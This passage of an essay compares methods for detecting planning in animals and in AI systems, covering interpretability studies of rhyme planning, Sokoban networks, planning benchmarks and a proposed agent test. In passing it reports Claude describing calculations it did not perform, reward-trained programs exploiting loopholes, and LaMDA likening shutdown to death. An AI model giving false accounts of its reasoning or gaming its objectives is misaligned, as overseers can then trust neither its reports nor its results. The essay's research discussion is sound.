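Where an animal lives can also matter. In a project that tested how well 176 primates of 12 species remembered the location of food for up to 30 seconds, 12 chimpanzees at a research centre in Leipzig did much better than 12 at Edinburgh Zoo. If researchers had compared ravens with only one of these groups, their conclusion could have depended on which group they chose. Farrar, Voudouris and Clayton (2021), in *Replications, Comparisons, Sampling and the Problem of Representativeness in Animal Cognition Research*, warn that small and unusual samples can prevent meaningful comparisons between species.

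### Starting from absence

Suddendorf and colleagues argue that researchers should rule out simpler explanations before crediting an animal with foresight, and that other laboratories should then repeat the result. Their best reason is that much preparation happens without thought. The bacterium *E. coli*, travelling through the human gut, switches on genes for digesting maltose a couple of hours before it reaches any. A greylag goose rolling an egg back to her nest will finish the movement even if someone takes the egg away. If most preparation in nature works like this, foresight is an unlikely explanation for any given case.

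The strength of this argument depends on which cases are being compared. A bacterium or a goose is a fair comparison for a squirrel burying nuts, but a poor one for an orangutan that saves a plastic pipe. The main rival to planning as an explanation of the orangutan's behavior is learning, and examples of instinct don't make learning more likely.

Suddendorf and colleagues also don't always follow their own rule. They describe the two dolphins at Disney World, which had to drop four weights into a container to get a fish. The dolphins fetched the weights one at a time when the weights were within 20 feet, but gradually began to carry several at once when the weights were farther away, up to nearly 150 feet. Suddendorf and colleagues accept this as evidence of some capacity to think ahead, although the dolphins could have learned over many trips that carrying more weights saved effort. Fitzpatrick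 has noticed that many researchers likewise state the canon more strictly than they apply it.

Povinelli (2020), in *Can Comparative Psychology Crack its Toughest Nut?*, doubts that comparative psychologists are getting any closer to finding out whether animals have higher-order thoughts. If he is right, anyone who starts by assuming that animals lack such thoughts will remain sceptical, more because of that assumption than because of anything animals have done.

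A negative result can also reflect the limits of a study. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* warns that scientists often report a non-significant result as if it showed there was no effect. With 9 percent power, a study would miss a real effect 91 percent of the time. The failure to repeat the breakfast experiment with Canada jays is therefore a poor reason to say that they don't plan. Weak statistics make both the successes and the failures less convincing.

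Jacobs's complaint about an uneven burden of proof is most justified for lean explanations that nobody has tested. Sceptics could appeal to compensatory caching for years before Amodio and colleagues tested it and found no evidence for it. Critics were right to ask Raby's team for stronger evidence, but they should have held the alternative to the same standard.

The preregistered crow experiment is a better model, because believers in animal foresight and sceptics worked on it together. A similar joint test of a lean explanation would hold sceptics to the same standard.

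## How planning is detected in machines

A computer program is much easier to examine than a crow's brain, because researchers can save every number it calculates, change some of them and rerun the program from the same point. They have looked for planning this way in language models, which write text, and in programs that play games. But people use the word "planning" for several things that machines do, and each requires different evidence.

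### Programmed search, written plans and hidden look-ahead

Some programs look ahead because their designers wrote a search into them, as AlphaZero's designers did for chess. Designers can also build a search around a language model. Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023), in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, divided the work among several copies of GPT-4. One copy proposes moves and another rejects any that break the rules. A third predicts the result of each remaining move, and a fourth estimates how many steps would then be left. An ordinary program runs the copies in a fixed order and picks the move with the best predicted result.

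Anyone can see that this system looks ahead by reading the search in its code, so no experiment is needed. In *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026) recommend building systems this way, partly because people can then see how they work.

A language model can also write out a plan before acting, such as a list of steps for repairing software. The plan becomes part of the text the model works from, so it can guide what the model does next. Developers now use rewards to train "reasoning models", such as DeepSeek-R1, to write long passages of reasoning before they answer. Liu and colleagues compare this to the psychologist's method of asking people to think aloud.

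What a model writes isn't always a good guide to how it reached its answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives the example of Claude, the company's language model, adding 36 and 59. When researchers asked how it had got 95, Claude described carrying the one, as taught in school. But inside the network, one set of calculations had estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit.

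That explanation came after the answer, so it couldn't have affected the answer. Another of Anthropic's examples gives more reason to doubt written plans. When the researchers asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but they found no trace of one in the network. A researcher could test whether a model follows its written plan by changing one step of the plan and seeing whether the model's actions change to match.

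Machine planning is hardest to detect when nobody programmed it and it leaves no written trace. This case is also the closest to that of the orangutan with its tool, because researchers have no code or written record that would show whether the ape planned.

### What predicting the next word leaves open

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Developers first train the model on a vast amount of existing text, adjusting it to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next.

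A network that produces one word at a time could still plan ahead, because its calculations for each word may also involve later words. Similarly, a chess player makes one move at a time but considers later moves before making it.

The right next word can also depend on a later one. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that continues with "an" instead of the more common "a" has probably taken account of the word "accountant" before writing it.

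The way developers train these models gives some reason to expect little planning. If a model fails to foresee "accountant" during training and gives "an" a low probability, the training text supplies "an" anyway, so the mistake doesn't spoil the rest of the sentence. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models face more pressure to plan when they train on text they have written, because they have to continue from their own mistakes. Researchers can't tell from these arguments whether a particular model looks ahead, so they have to examine the network.

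### A rhyme in place before the line begins

The best-known evidence comes from a study of rhyme in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

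The team had expected to show that the model didn't plan. They thought it would write most of the second line without regard to the ending and then find a word that rhymed.

Individual units in such a network are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. The researchers trained a second network to imitate parts of the first using 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable concept. They traced which features had led to the word "rabbit", then checked the result by altering the corresponding activity in Claude itself.

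Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", taken from a different poem, it wrote a line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The same change at any other position had no effect on the last word. The researchers also added the "rabbit" or "green" feature in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended the line with that word 70 percent of the time.

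The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" feature helped produce "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model's wording changed to suit "habit".

A lean explanation, that the feature simply makes everything connected with rabbits more likely, doesn't account for why the altered lines usually led up to the word "rabbit" and ended with it. It could explain the hopping in "Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit", but most of the words in "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit", an altered line from another poem, have no special connection with rabbits.

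This is good evidence that the model sometimes has a rhyme in place before it starts a line, but it doesn't show how often. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or their method may have missed the plan. Across all the tasks they studied, the method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts, and they chose their published examples from these successes.

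### Telling planning from improvisation

Being able to read a future word in a network's activity isn't enough to show that the network is planning. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Its activity might well reveal numbers it hasn't written yet, but counting in twos doesn't require planning. Rats' place cells raise the same problem, since activity that predicts a rat's destination may represent only its route.

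*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) proposes two criteria that researchers could apply to any language model. A feature counts as planning for a later token only if it meets both.

One criterion is future-token encoding, meaning that a feature in a language model represents a later token. The model's last step turns the network's activity into a score for every possible token. If researchers pass the feature directly to this step, the later token should be among those with the highest scores, such as the top ten.

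The other criterion is precursor influence. The researchers weaken the feature at an earlier point in the text:

**h**′ = **h** − α**d**

Here **h** is the network's activity at that point, **d** is the direction in that activity that corresponds to the feature, and α is a positive number that sets how strongly Nainani and colleagues suppress the feature. They then let the model continue writing. For this to count as planning, suppressing the feature must change the next token and at least one other token before the planned one, and the planned token must no longer appear. If a feature encodes a later token but affects the text only when that token is about to appear, they call it improvisation.

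They tested Gemma-2-2B, a widely studied small model from Google. Given the line about the carrot, it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both criteria anywhere in the line. The features for "habit" affected the text only at the last word, where clues about sound and meaning came together. Claude and Gemma both produced an acceptable rhyme, and nobody could have told from the poems that Claude had probably planned its rhyme and Gemma hadn't.

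Nainani and colleagues also examined 60 short programming tasks that Gemma could solve. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and couldn't assign either label to the remaining 36. In one task, the model had to sort a list of school subjects by their marks. Each entry gave the subject first and then the mark, which was item 1 because Python counts from 0. The model called a sorting function, then wrote a comma and an instruction to sort by item 1. A feature for "1" was active before it wrote the comma. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket without adding the instruction, and the program failed.

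Another example suggests that the criteria can be too generous. Gemma was given the task of calculating tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid, and it correctly used the formula *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6. Features for the "2" in this formula met both criteria, but the earliest was active at the word "find" in the instructions, apparently before the words that described the problem. Gemma processes text from left to right, so its activity at "find" can't depend on later words, and that feature is very unlikely to have been part of a plan to use the formula. Suppressing it may have disrupted the answer for some other reason, although features that became active later could still have been part of a plan.

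The method could also miss plans because it depends on a list of features that another program extracted from the network. Gemma's poem is therefore only moderate evidence that the model didn't plan.

A model can also plan badly. Nainani and colleagues compared Gemma before and after developers trained it to follow instructions. The earlier version solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. With the tetrahedral numbers, it had features for the correct "2" but also for a minus sign that belonged to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign, it wrote the correct formula. If they had looked only at its wrong answer, they might have concluded that it hadn't planned.

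### Larger models and piecemeal planning

Hanna and Ameisen asked whether planning becomes more common as models grow. Their main analysis covered Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They counted a model as planning only if its representation of a later word caused it both to write that word and to write a context that fits the word. They call the first effect forward planning and the second backward planning.

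The models had to choose between "a" and "an" before a word they hadn't yet written. All of them usually got "a" right, which is weak evidence of planning because "a" is much more common. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". Larger models did better on "an", but of those in the main analysis, only the 14-billion-parameter model got it right more than 80 percent of the time. In another task, models had to say how many dogs were left after some had gone. Models smaller than 14 billion parameters could work out the number but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

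In the larger models, a feature for "accountant" was active before the article and helped produce "an". When the researchers removed such features, the models did worse on "an" but hardly worse on "a". Strengthening these features fivefold corrected many of the mistakes with "an", while strengthening random features didn't help.

The models may treat "an accountant" as a single long word, in which case they wouldn't need to plan. Hanna and Ameisen reply that they found similar features in the task with the dogs, where the model had to choose "is" because the next word would be "1". A model is much less likely to treat "is 1" as one word.

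This is planning over a very short distance, and the models did little more when they wrote couplets. The 14-billion model found an exact rhyme about 60 percent of the time, but it usually began the second line with no particular ending planned. Near the end of that line, features that recognise the approaching line break caused the network to draw on features for the sound of the first line's ending. In one couplet, the model used the sound of "stayed" in this way and ended with "laid".

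The researchers then replaced the features for the original rhyme with those for a different one. The 14-billion-parameter model produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, so these features influenced its choice of the last word. The other words in the line often changed too.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the changed lines led up to the new rhyme by removing the last word and having the model finish each line again, with the new rhyme's features still in place. The model reached the new rhyme no more often from the changed lines than from the original ones. This check is useful because altering a network can change many words without making them part of a plan. A few features in the larger models did prepare for short phrases such as "in the night".

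Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models have piecemeal planning abilities, not one general planner. A model may learn to anticipate "accountant" because the choice between "a" and "an" comes up constantly in its training text, but never learn to build a line of verse towards a rhyme. They studied a single family of models, so their results can't show that size has the same effect in others. The difference between Qwen and Claude on couplets could come from size, training or the poems the researchers chose. Outsiders can't easily find out which, because Anthropic doesn't release Claude's network.

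### Routes in a box-pushing game

The model-free Sokoban program mentioned earlier gives stronger evidence of a plan with several steps. The player has to push boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read two predictions about each square from the network's activity: the direction from which the program would next enter it, and the direction in which the program would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the program stand still for five steps at the start, the predicted routes became more accurate, as one would expect if the program was using the time to improve a plan.

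They then designed levels in which the program could reach the boxes by a short route or a long one. It normally took the short route. The researchers altered its activity to mark the squares on the short route as ones it would never enter and the start of the long route as its next step. When they made this change in the network's last layer, the program took the long route and solved the level 98.8 percent of the time, compared with 27.8 percent for random changes of similar size. When they did the same with two routes for pushing a box, the figures were 80.6 and 4.1 percent.

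Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a similar network plans. It stores its plans in path channels, which are grids of numbers laid over the board. A high number on a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The network starts a route from both the box and the target and extends each part one square at a time until they meet. If a route runs into a wall, negative numbers spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so another route can develop.

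The connections that extend these routes encode how each move changes a position, so the network has learned part of the model that its designers left out. Calling what it learned "model-free" is therefore misleading, although the term fairly describes how they trained it.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested their account by erasing what different parts of the network had stored from one step to the next. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels cut the rate of solved levels by 41.3 percent, while erasing the 37 channels that don't store routes cut it by 10.5 percent. They also used their account to improve the network. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after they made the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong. This result would be unlikely if they had misunderstood what those connections do.

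The network represents where its moves will take a box, revises that route when it meets an obstacle, and acts on the result. This meets the definition of planning used for the orangutan much more clearly than a feature for "rabbit" does. But Sokoban has a fixed board and simple rules, and the network's activity is laid out like the board, which makes its plans unusually easy to read. Nobody has analyzed a large language model's planning in comparable detail.

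### Puzzles with disguised names

Most tests of language models still measure only their output. Models did poorly on these tests in 2022 and 2023. Many used Blocksworld, in which a model has to list the moves that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. A harder version, Mystery Blocksworld, gives the blocks and actions arbitrary names, so a model can't rely on familiar phrases about stacking.

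Mondal and colleagues describe other tests from 2023 in which language models had to find routes between connected rooms. The aim was to see whether the models could use a cognitive map, which is a representation of how places are related. Their routes went round in loops or passed through doors that didn't exist. Yet the models could often recognise the same moves as impossible when researchers asked about them separately. They seemed to have much of the necessary knowledge but not to apply it when planning.

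One system divides its work among copies of GPT-4. On a reworded version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, it solved nearly seven times as many three-disk problems as GPT-4 did alone, and it never proposed an illegal move. It also did well when the researchers removed a connection between two rooms, a change similar to blocking the path in Tolman's maze. But when they changed the value of the rewards, it did no better than GPT-4 given a few worked examples.

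Newer language models have largely overcome the early failures, even without an added search program. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) tested them on problems from a 2023 competition for planning programs. GPT-5 solved 205 tasks, about as many as LAMA, a well-established program that searches for plans, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 233. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 tasks, more than Scorpion Maidu, another specialised planner.

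The researchers also replaced every name in the problems with a random string of characters. The rules stayed the same, so a conventional planner would be solving the same problem.

| Model | Tasks solved with ordinary names | Tasks solved with disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

All three did worse, so familiar words evidently help. But GPT-5 still solved about three-quarters as many tasks as before, which it could hardly have done by repeating phrases it had seen about blocks and tables. The lower score doesn't prove that it relied on such phrases for the rest, because random strings are harder to keep track of and people would probably make more mistakes with them too.

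These scores are good evidence that the models can produce working plans for unfamiliar-looking problems, but they don't show how the models do it, because the test counts only the finished plan. LAMA and GPT-5 solved about the same number of tasks. LAMA runs a search that people wrote, while GPT-5 might try out moves in its written reasoning, look ahead inside the network, or do both.

### The length of a task

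METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long tasks take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. A system with a "time horizon" of two hours would complete about half the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The time horizon does not measure how long the system itself works or how far ahead it plans.

A system repairing software might run the program's tests, fix the first error they report, and repeat this for hours without planning beyond the next error. Another might predict at the start that two parts of the software will eventually have to exchange data, and design the first part accordingly. Both could finish the same task with the same score.

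Researchers could distinguish a system that plans ahead from one that only reacts to errors by telling it at the start of a task that a tool it normally uses will be unavailable in the last stage. A system that plans ahead should do the early work differently, while one that only reacts should carry on as usual until the tool is missing.

The length of a task is therefore not a reliable measure of how much foresight it requires. A person can finish a Sokoban level in a few minutes, but only by thinking about where a box will end up before pushing it.

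## What the animal dispute implies for attributing planning to machines

An AI system that finishes a long task may have planned it, or it may have recalled how people usually do such tasks. Similarly, a raven that takes the right stone may be planning, or it may just have come to like the stone. In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) think AI researchers should borrow the methods that comparative psychologists developed for such cases, so that they neither overestimate nor underestimate machines' abilities. Cheke also ran the experiment in which Eurasian jays stored different foods in two boxes.

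Some researchers already test machines with experiments designed for animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes the Animal-AI Testbed, whose 300 tasks in 2019 included using tools and waiting for a reward. In a 2022 comparison, programs did about as well as children aged six to ten at basic navigation but worse at tracking hidden objects and taking detours. Those programs are now old, and language models need different tests, but the same controls apply.

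### What the controls become

Critics of the raven study pointed out that only the stone and the bottle cap had ever brought the birds food. A language model's equivalent of this reward history is mainly its training data. A model that has read a problem with its solution can produce the right plan from memory, and having read a similar one may help it almost as much. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* warns that tests designed for people can mislead when a system is good at memorising, retrieving near matches or exploiting shortcuts.

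Past experience is harder to rule out as an explanation for apparent planning in a language model than in a raven. Kabadayi and Osvath knew what their ravens had practised, but developers often keep their training data private, and nobody could read all of it anyway. The ravens learned what a cap was for, but nobody taught them to save one. A language model, however, has been trained on countless plans that people wrote out in full, often with the reason for each step.

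A model's nearest equivalent to an animal's first trial is a problem that isn't in its training data. A reworded version of an old problem doesn't count if the answer is the same. But the new problem can resemble old ones. People plan new journeys using what they already know about trains, and a model that applies a familiar method to a new problem may still be working out where each step leads.

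An animal can face a task for the first time only once, but researchers can give a language model a thousand first trials by restarting it, if it keeps no memory between sessions. However, those trials all test a single subject and may reveal little about other models.

The New Caledonian crows needed a stone on some trials and a hook on others. Researchers can test a machine in a similar way by changing the goal or the relevant facts while keeping the wording almost the same. In an old puzzle, a farmer has to ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, taking only one at a time and never leaving the goat alone with either of the others. This takes seven crossings. If the boat can hold all three, one crossing is enough, and a model that still lists seven is probably repeating the famous answer.

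### Giving a machine a fair chance

Comparative psychologists also try to avoid tests that are poorly suited to an animal. Voudouris and colleagues describe dogs that seemed unable to keep track of hidden objects. An experimenter put a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and then showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the reward, but they did better on other tests, and later research suggested that they had been following the container.

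Language models can have similar trouble with arithmetic. A common number such as 100 may be a single token, which makes a sum like 100100100 + 999999 harder to compute. Models do much better when researchers reduce this problem.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use the term "auxiliary oversight" for assuming that a model that fails a test must lack the ability being tested. In one study they discuss, people did better than language models on sentences with several nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When another researcher included a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. The comparison between ravens and four-year-old children had the same flaw, although there the unequal conditions favoured the ravens.

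In a fair test of planning, researchers would explain the task to a model as fully as they would to a person and let it write out its reasoning. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a student who can't solve a maths problem mentally but succeeds at once with pen and paper. Deciding which tools to allow is harder. A model can reasonably use a short program to count if the test isn't about counting, but if it can use a program that searches for plans, that program may do all the planning. Examples in the prompt can also give away the answer, as Clever Hans's questioners did.

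Millière and Rathkopf also warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", which means denying that a machine has an ability because it does the task differently from people. A model that has learned a general method for addition is competent at it, even if no person adds that way, whereas a model that has only memorised a huge table of sums is not. Similarly, the Sokoban network extends a route from both ends at once, which counts as planning whether or not people do it. A program that looked up the right move for every position in a table could make the same moves without planning.

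Cameron Buckner also finds anthropofabulation in criticism of machines, because he thinks critics often hold neural networks to standards that people fail. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), he discusses the complaint that programs trained by reward exploit loopholes instead of solving the intended problem. People exploit loopholes too. In the video game Fallout 4, players can gain experience points by building and dismantling copper statues of a baseball player for twelve hours straight. This doesn't show that they can't plan. A program that exploits a loophole may also be planning well, for a goal its designers didn't intend.

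People are also unreliable at explaining their own choices. When researchers in some experiments secretly give people an option they didn't choose, most people readily explain why they chose it. A model's false account of how it reached an answer is therefore poor evidence that it didn't plan.

Buckner is less convincing about the complaint that neural networks need too much practice. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, played over 100 million games against itself, while its human opponent Lee Sedol can't have played more than 50,000. Buckner argues that a child's ten minutes with a toy may provide tens of thousands of examples, because the child sees the toy from many angles and the brain replays the experience later. For this argument to close the gap in Go, each of Lee's games would have to count as at least 2,000. But how much practice a system needed is a separate question from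 whether it now plans.

Buckner deliberately leaves language aside, but *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) finds a similar risk there. Critics may expect near-perfect accuracy from a model before crediting it with human-like competence, while excusing people's mistakes.

### A spoon test for a software agent

A software agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks on a computer. Suppose an agent has to write a report using two unconnected computers. It starts on the first, can take only one file to the second, and cannot return. The figures for the report are in a locked database on the second computer.

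Two invented programs, Tarn and Vell, produce such databases, and each kind has its own key. The agent's instructions include equal numbers of examples of opening each kind, so neither key has worked more often in the examples. The first computer holds both keys, a style guide for the report and an old draft. The agent reads a note that describes the database as a Tarn database, does some unrelated work and then has to choose a file. The researchers vary only the note's description of events before the agent arrives.

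| What the agent learns from the note | File chosen by matching the key to the database described | File chosen by matching the key to the last program named | File it will need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing will change | Tarn key | Tarn key | Tarn key |
| Someone will convert the database to Vell | Tarn key | Vell key | Vell key |
| Someone will unlock the database | Tarn key | Tarn key | Style guide |
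| Someone considered converting it to Vell but decided not to | Tarn key | Vell key | Tarn key |

Each of the two simple rules gives the right answer in two of the four versions, so success on any one version would be little evidence of planning. The results would favour planning if the agent chose correctly in all four from its first attempt, and still did so when the researchers used other invented names. If it kept taking the key that usually goes with the database described, the results would favour recall. The agent's mistakes would be as useful as its score, because each rule produces a different pattern of errors. Alex Taylor and his colleagues call this approach "signature testing", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

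The researchers should also check that the agent can pick the right key when the database is in front of it. If it can't, its failure in the main test isn't evidence about planning. An hour's delay makes a crow remember which apparatus it saw, but it would add little to the agent's test because the note normally stays in the text that the model works from.

A sceptic could say that this only tests reading comprehension, since the agent has to choose a file and can search the note for a relevant sentence. In a harder version, the agent could copy a file at any time during its work, and nobody would remind it to. This is closer to Tulving's story, in which nobody tells the girl to take a spoon to bed.

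Researchers with access to the model could also examine its internal activity as it copies the Vell key. If they found activity representing a Vell database, they could change it to represent a Tarn database. If the agent then took the Tarn key instead, that would be strong evidence that it chose the key because of what it expected to find.

### Text that imitates a planner

People easily believe that fluent systems have mental abilities. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, leaked his conversations with the company's language model LaMDA because he had come to believe it could feel. LaMDA had written that being turned off "would be exactly like death for me".

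Andrews and Birch use this case to explain what they call the "gaming problem" in *To know if we've created sentient AI, we first need to understand animal sentience*, an essay reprinted by YFile (2023). A model trained on human text has learned a great deal about what people find convincing. It can therefore produce the signs of a feeling without having the feeling or intending to deceive, so those signs are no longer evidence of the feeling.

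Language models can learn from human text how to seem convincing. Andrews and Birch think this problem doesn't arise with animals, because octopuses and crabs don't learn from human text. Birch makes the same point about mice in IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*. This slightly overstates the difference, since Clever Hans, a horse, learned from people how to seem able to calculate. But Hans could learn only from his questioners' movements, while a language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing.

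The gaming problem was raised about feeling, but it also applies to the language of planning. A model that writes "I'll take this key because I'll need it later" has read about many people who did that, so the sentence is weak evidence that the model is planning. Choosing the right key in a problem with invented names and altered facts is better evidence, because the model can't have read the answer. A system can imitate pain without being in pain, but it can't keep choosing correctly in new situations unless it somehow uses information about them. The gaming problem is therefore less serious for claims about planning than for claims about feeling.

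Andrews and Birch recommend examining a system's computations instead of relying on its behaviour. Millière and Rathkopf caution that researchers can find a pattern in a network that seems meaningful but has little effect on what the network does. Researchers therefore need to alter the network's activity as well as read it.

### Ancestry and access

When an orangutan saves a tool as a person might, the two species' shared ancestry gives some reason to think that similar processes are responsible. This reason is weaker for ravens and doesn't apply to language models. Developers train language models on human writing, so the models' output would look human whether or not they produced it in a human way.

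A program that copied an animal's brain neuron by neuron would be an exception. Ancestry matters here mainly as evidence of shared internal organisation, and the program would share the animal's organisation despite having no ancestors. According to Andrews and Birch, researchers tried this with a nematode worm in 2014 and used the result to control a Lego robot.

Researchers can partly make up for the lack of shared ancestry by looking inside the machine. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience* (2026) describes language models as "fully observable" and therefore easier to study than living things. But researchers can see every number in a network without understanding it, and Anthropic's method did not produce a satisfying explanation for most prompts.

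The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis has no clear equivalent for machines. A language model has no thirst that comes and goes, so researchers can't satisfy it and then see whether the model provides for later thirst. They can give the model a new goal to pursue later, but success would show only that it can prepare for a goal in its instructions.

### Next-word prediction and association

A system may learn to look ahead in order to predict words well or to earn rewards, as the Sokoban network did. The common objection that a language model "only predicts the next word" therefore does not rule out planning, and neither does the similar claim by sceptics about animals that a raven "only learned by association". Nainani and colleagues start by presuming that a model trained to predict words would improvise, but they treat this as something to test.

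The objection that association explains apparent planning is stronger when it is as specific as Lind's. His equations state what a raven stores and how experience changes it, so they predict what the raven will do and could be shown wrong. Saying that a software agent "only predicts the next word" doesn't predict which key the agent will take. If a sensible person in the agent's position would write that they were taking the Vell key, a perfect predictor of that person's words would write the same thing. A critic needs to propose a particular simpler process that the spoon test could rule out, such as matching the key to the last program named.

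Lind also thinks researchers often reject associative explanations after considering only the simplest kinds of association. Critics of language models make a similar mistake if they picture a program that just counts which word usually follows another.

Someone who accepts that the crows planned shouldn't dismiss a machine that passes an equally good test just because of how it learned. They can reasonably ask for more evidence, since the machine, unlike the crows, was trained on text that includes many human plans. But they should say what evidence would be enough. Buckner warns that words such as "real" and "genuine" let critics raise the standard each time a system meets it.

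### Planning, feeling and death

Even strong evidence that a machine plans would not establish that it is conscious. The Sokoban network plans where to push boxes, but that gives no reason to think it feels anything. People usually imagine the future consciously when they plan, so calling a machine a planner can suggest, without evidence, that it has experiences too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that some psychological terms imply that a system may deserve moral concern, and that researchers should recognise this before applying them to AI.

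Evidence of feeling is different from evidence of planning. The signs of pain that Andrews and Birch describe in animals include tending a wound, avoiding a place where something painful happened, and giving up something valuable to escape a harmful stimulus once it becomes severe enough. None of these requires planning for tomorrow, and a machine could plan without doing any of them. A machine's report of pain is not enough evidence either, because, as Birch told Scientific American, the machine may be mimicking what it expects people to find satisfying.

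Some philosophers think death is worse for a being with desires about its future, because death prevents those desires from being fulfilled. For example, a woman who wants to see her daughter grow up would lose something that a being without such desires would not. Others think death is bad because it takes away a good life, whether or not the being looks forward to that life. If desires about the future do matter, finding out that an animal plans could affect how people should treat it.

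But planning behaviour alone doesn't show that a being has lasting desires of its own about its future. The software agent takes the Vell key because its instructions call for a report. If someone shut it down halfway, the report would remain unfinished, but that wouldn't show that anything bad had happened to the agent. Death could be bad for it in this way only if its life could go well or badly for it and it had such desires. LaMDA's words about death are not evidence of either, because it learned to write from text by people who fear death.

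An orangutan is a much better candidate, because there is separate evidence that apes can feel. But saving a tool overnight would show at most that the orangutan wants to have grapes tomorrow, which is much less than wanting to go on living.
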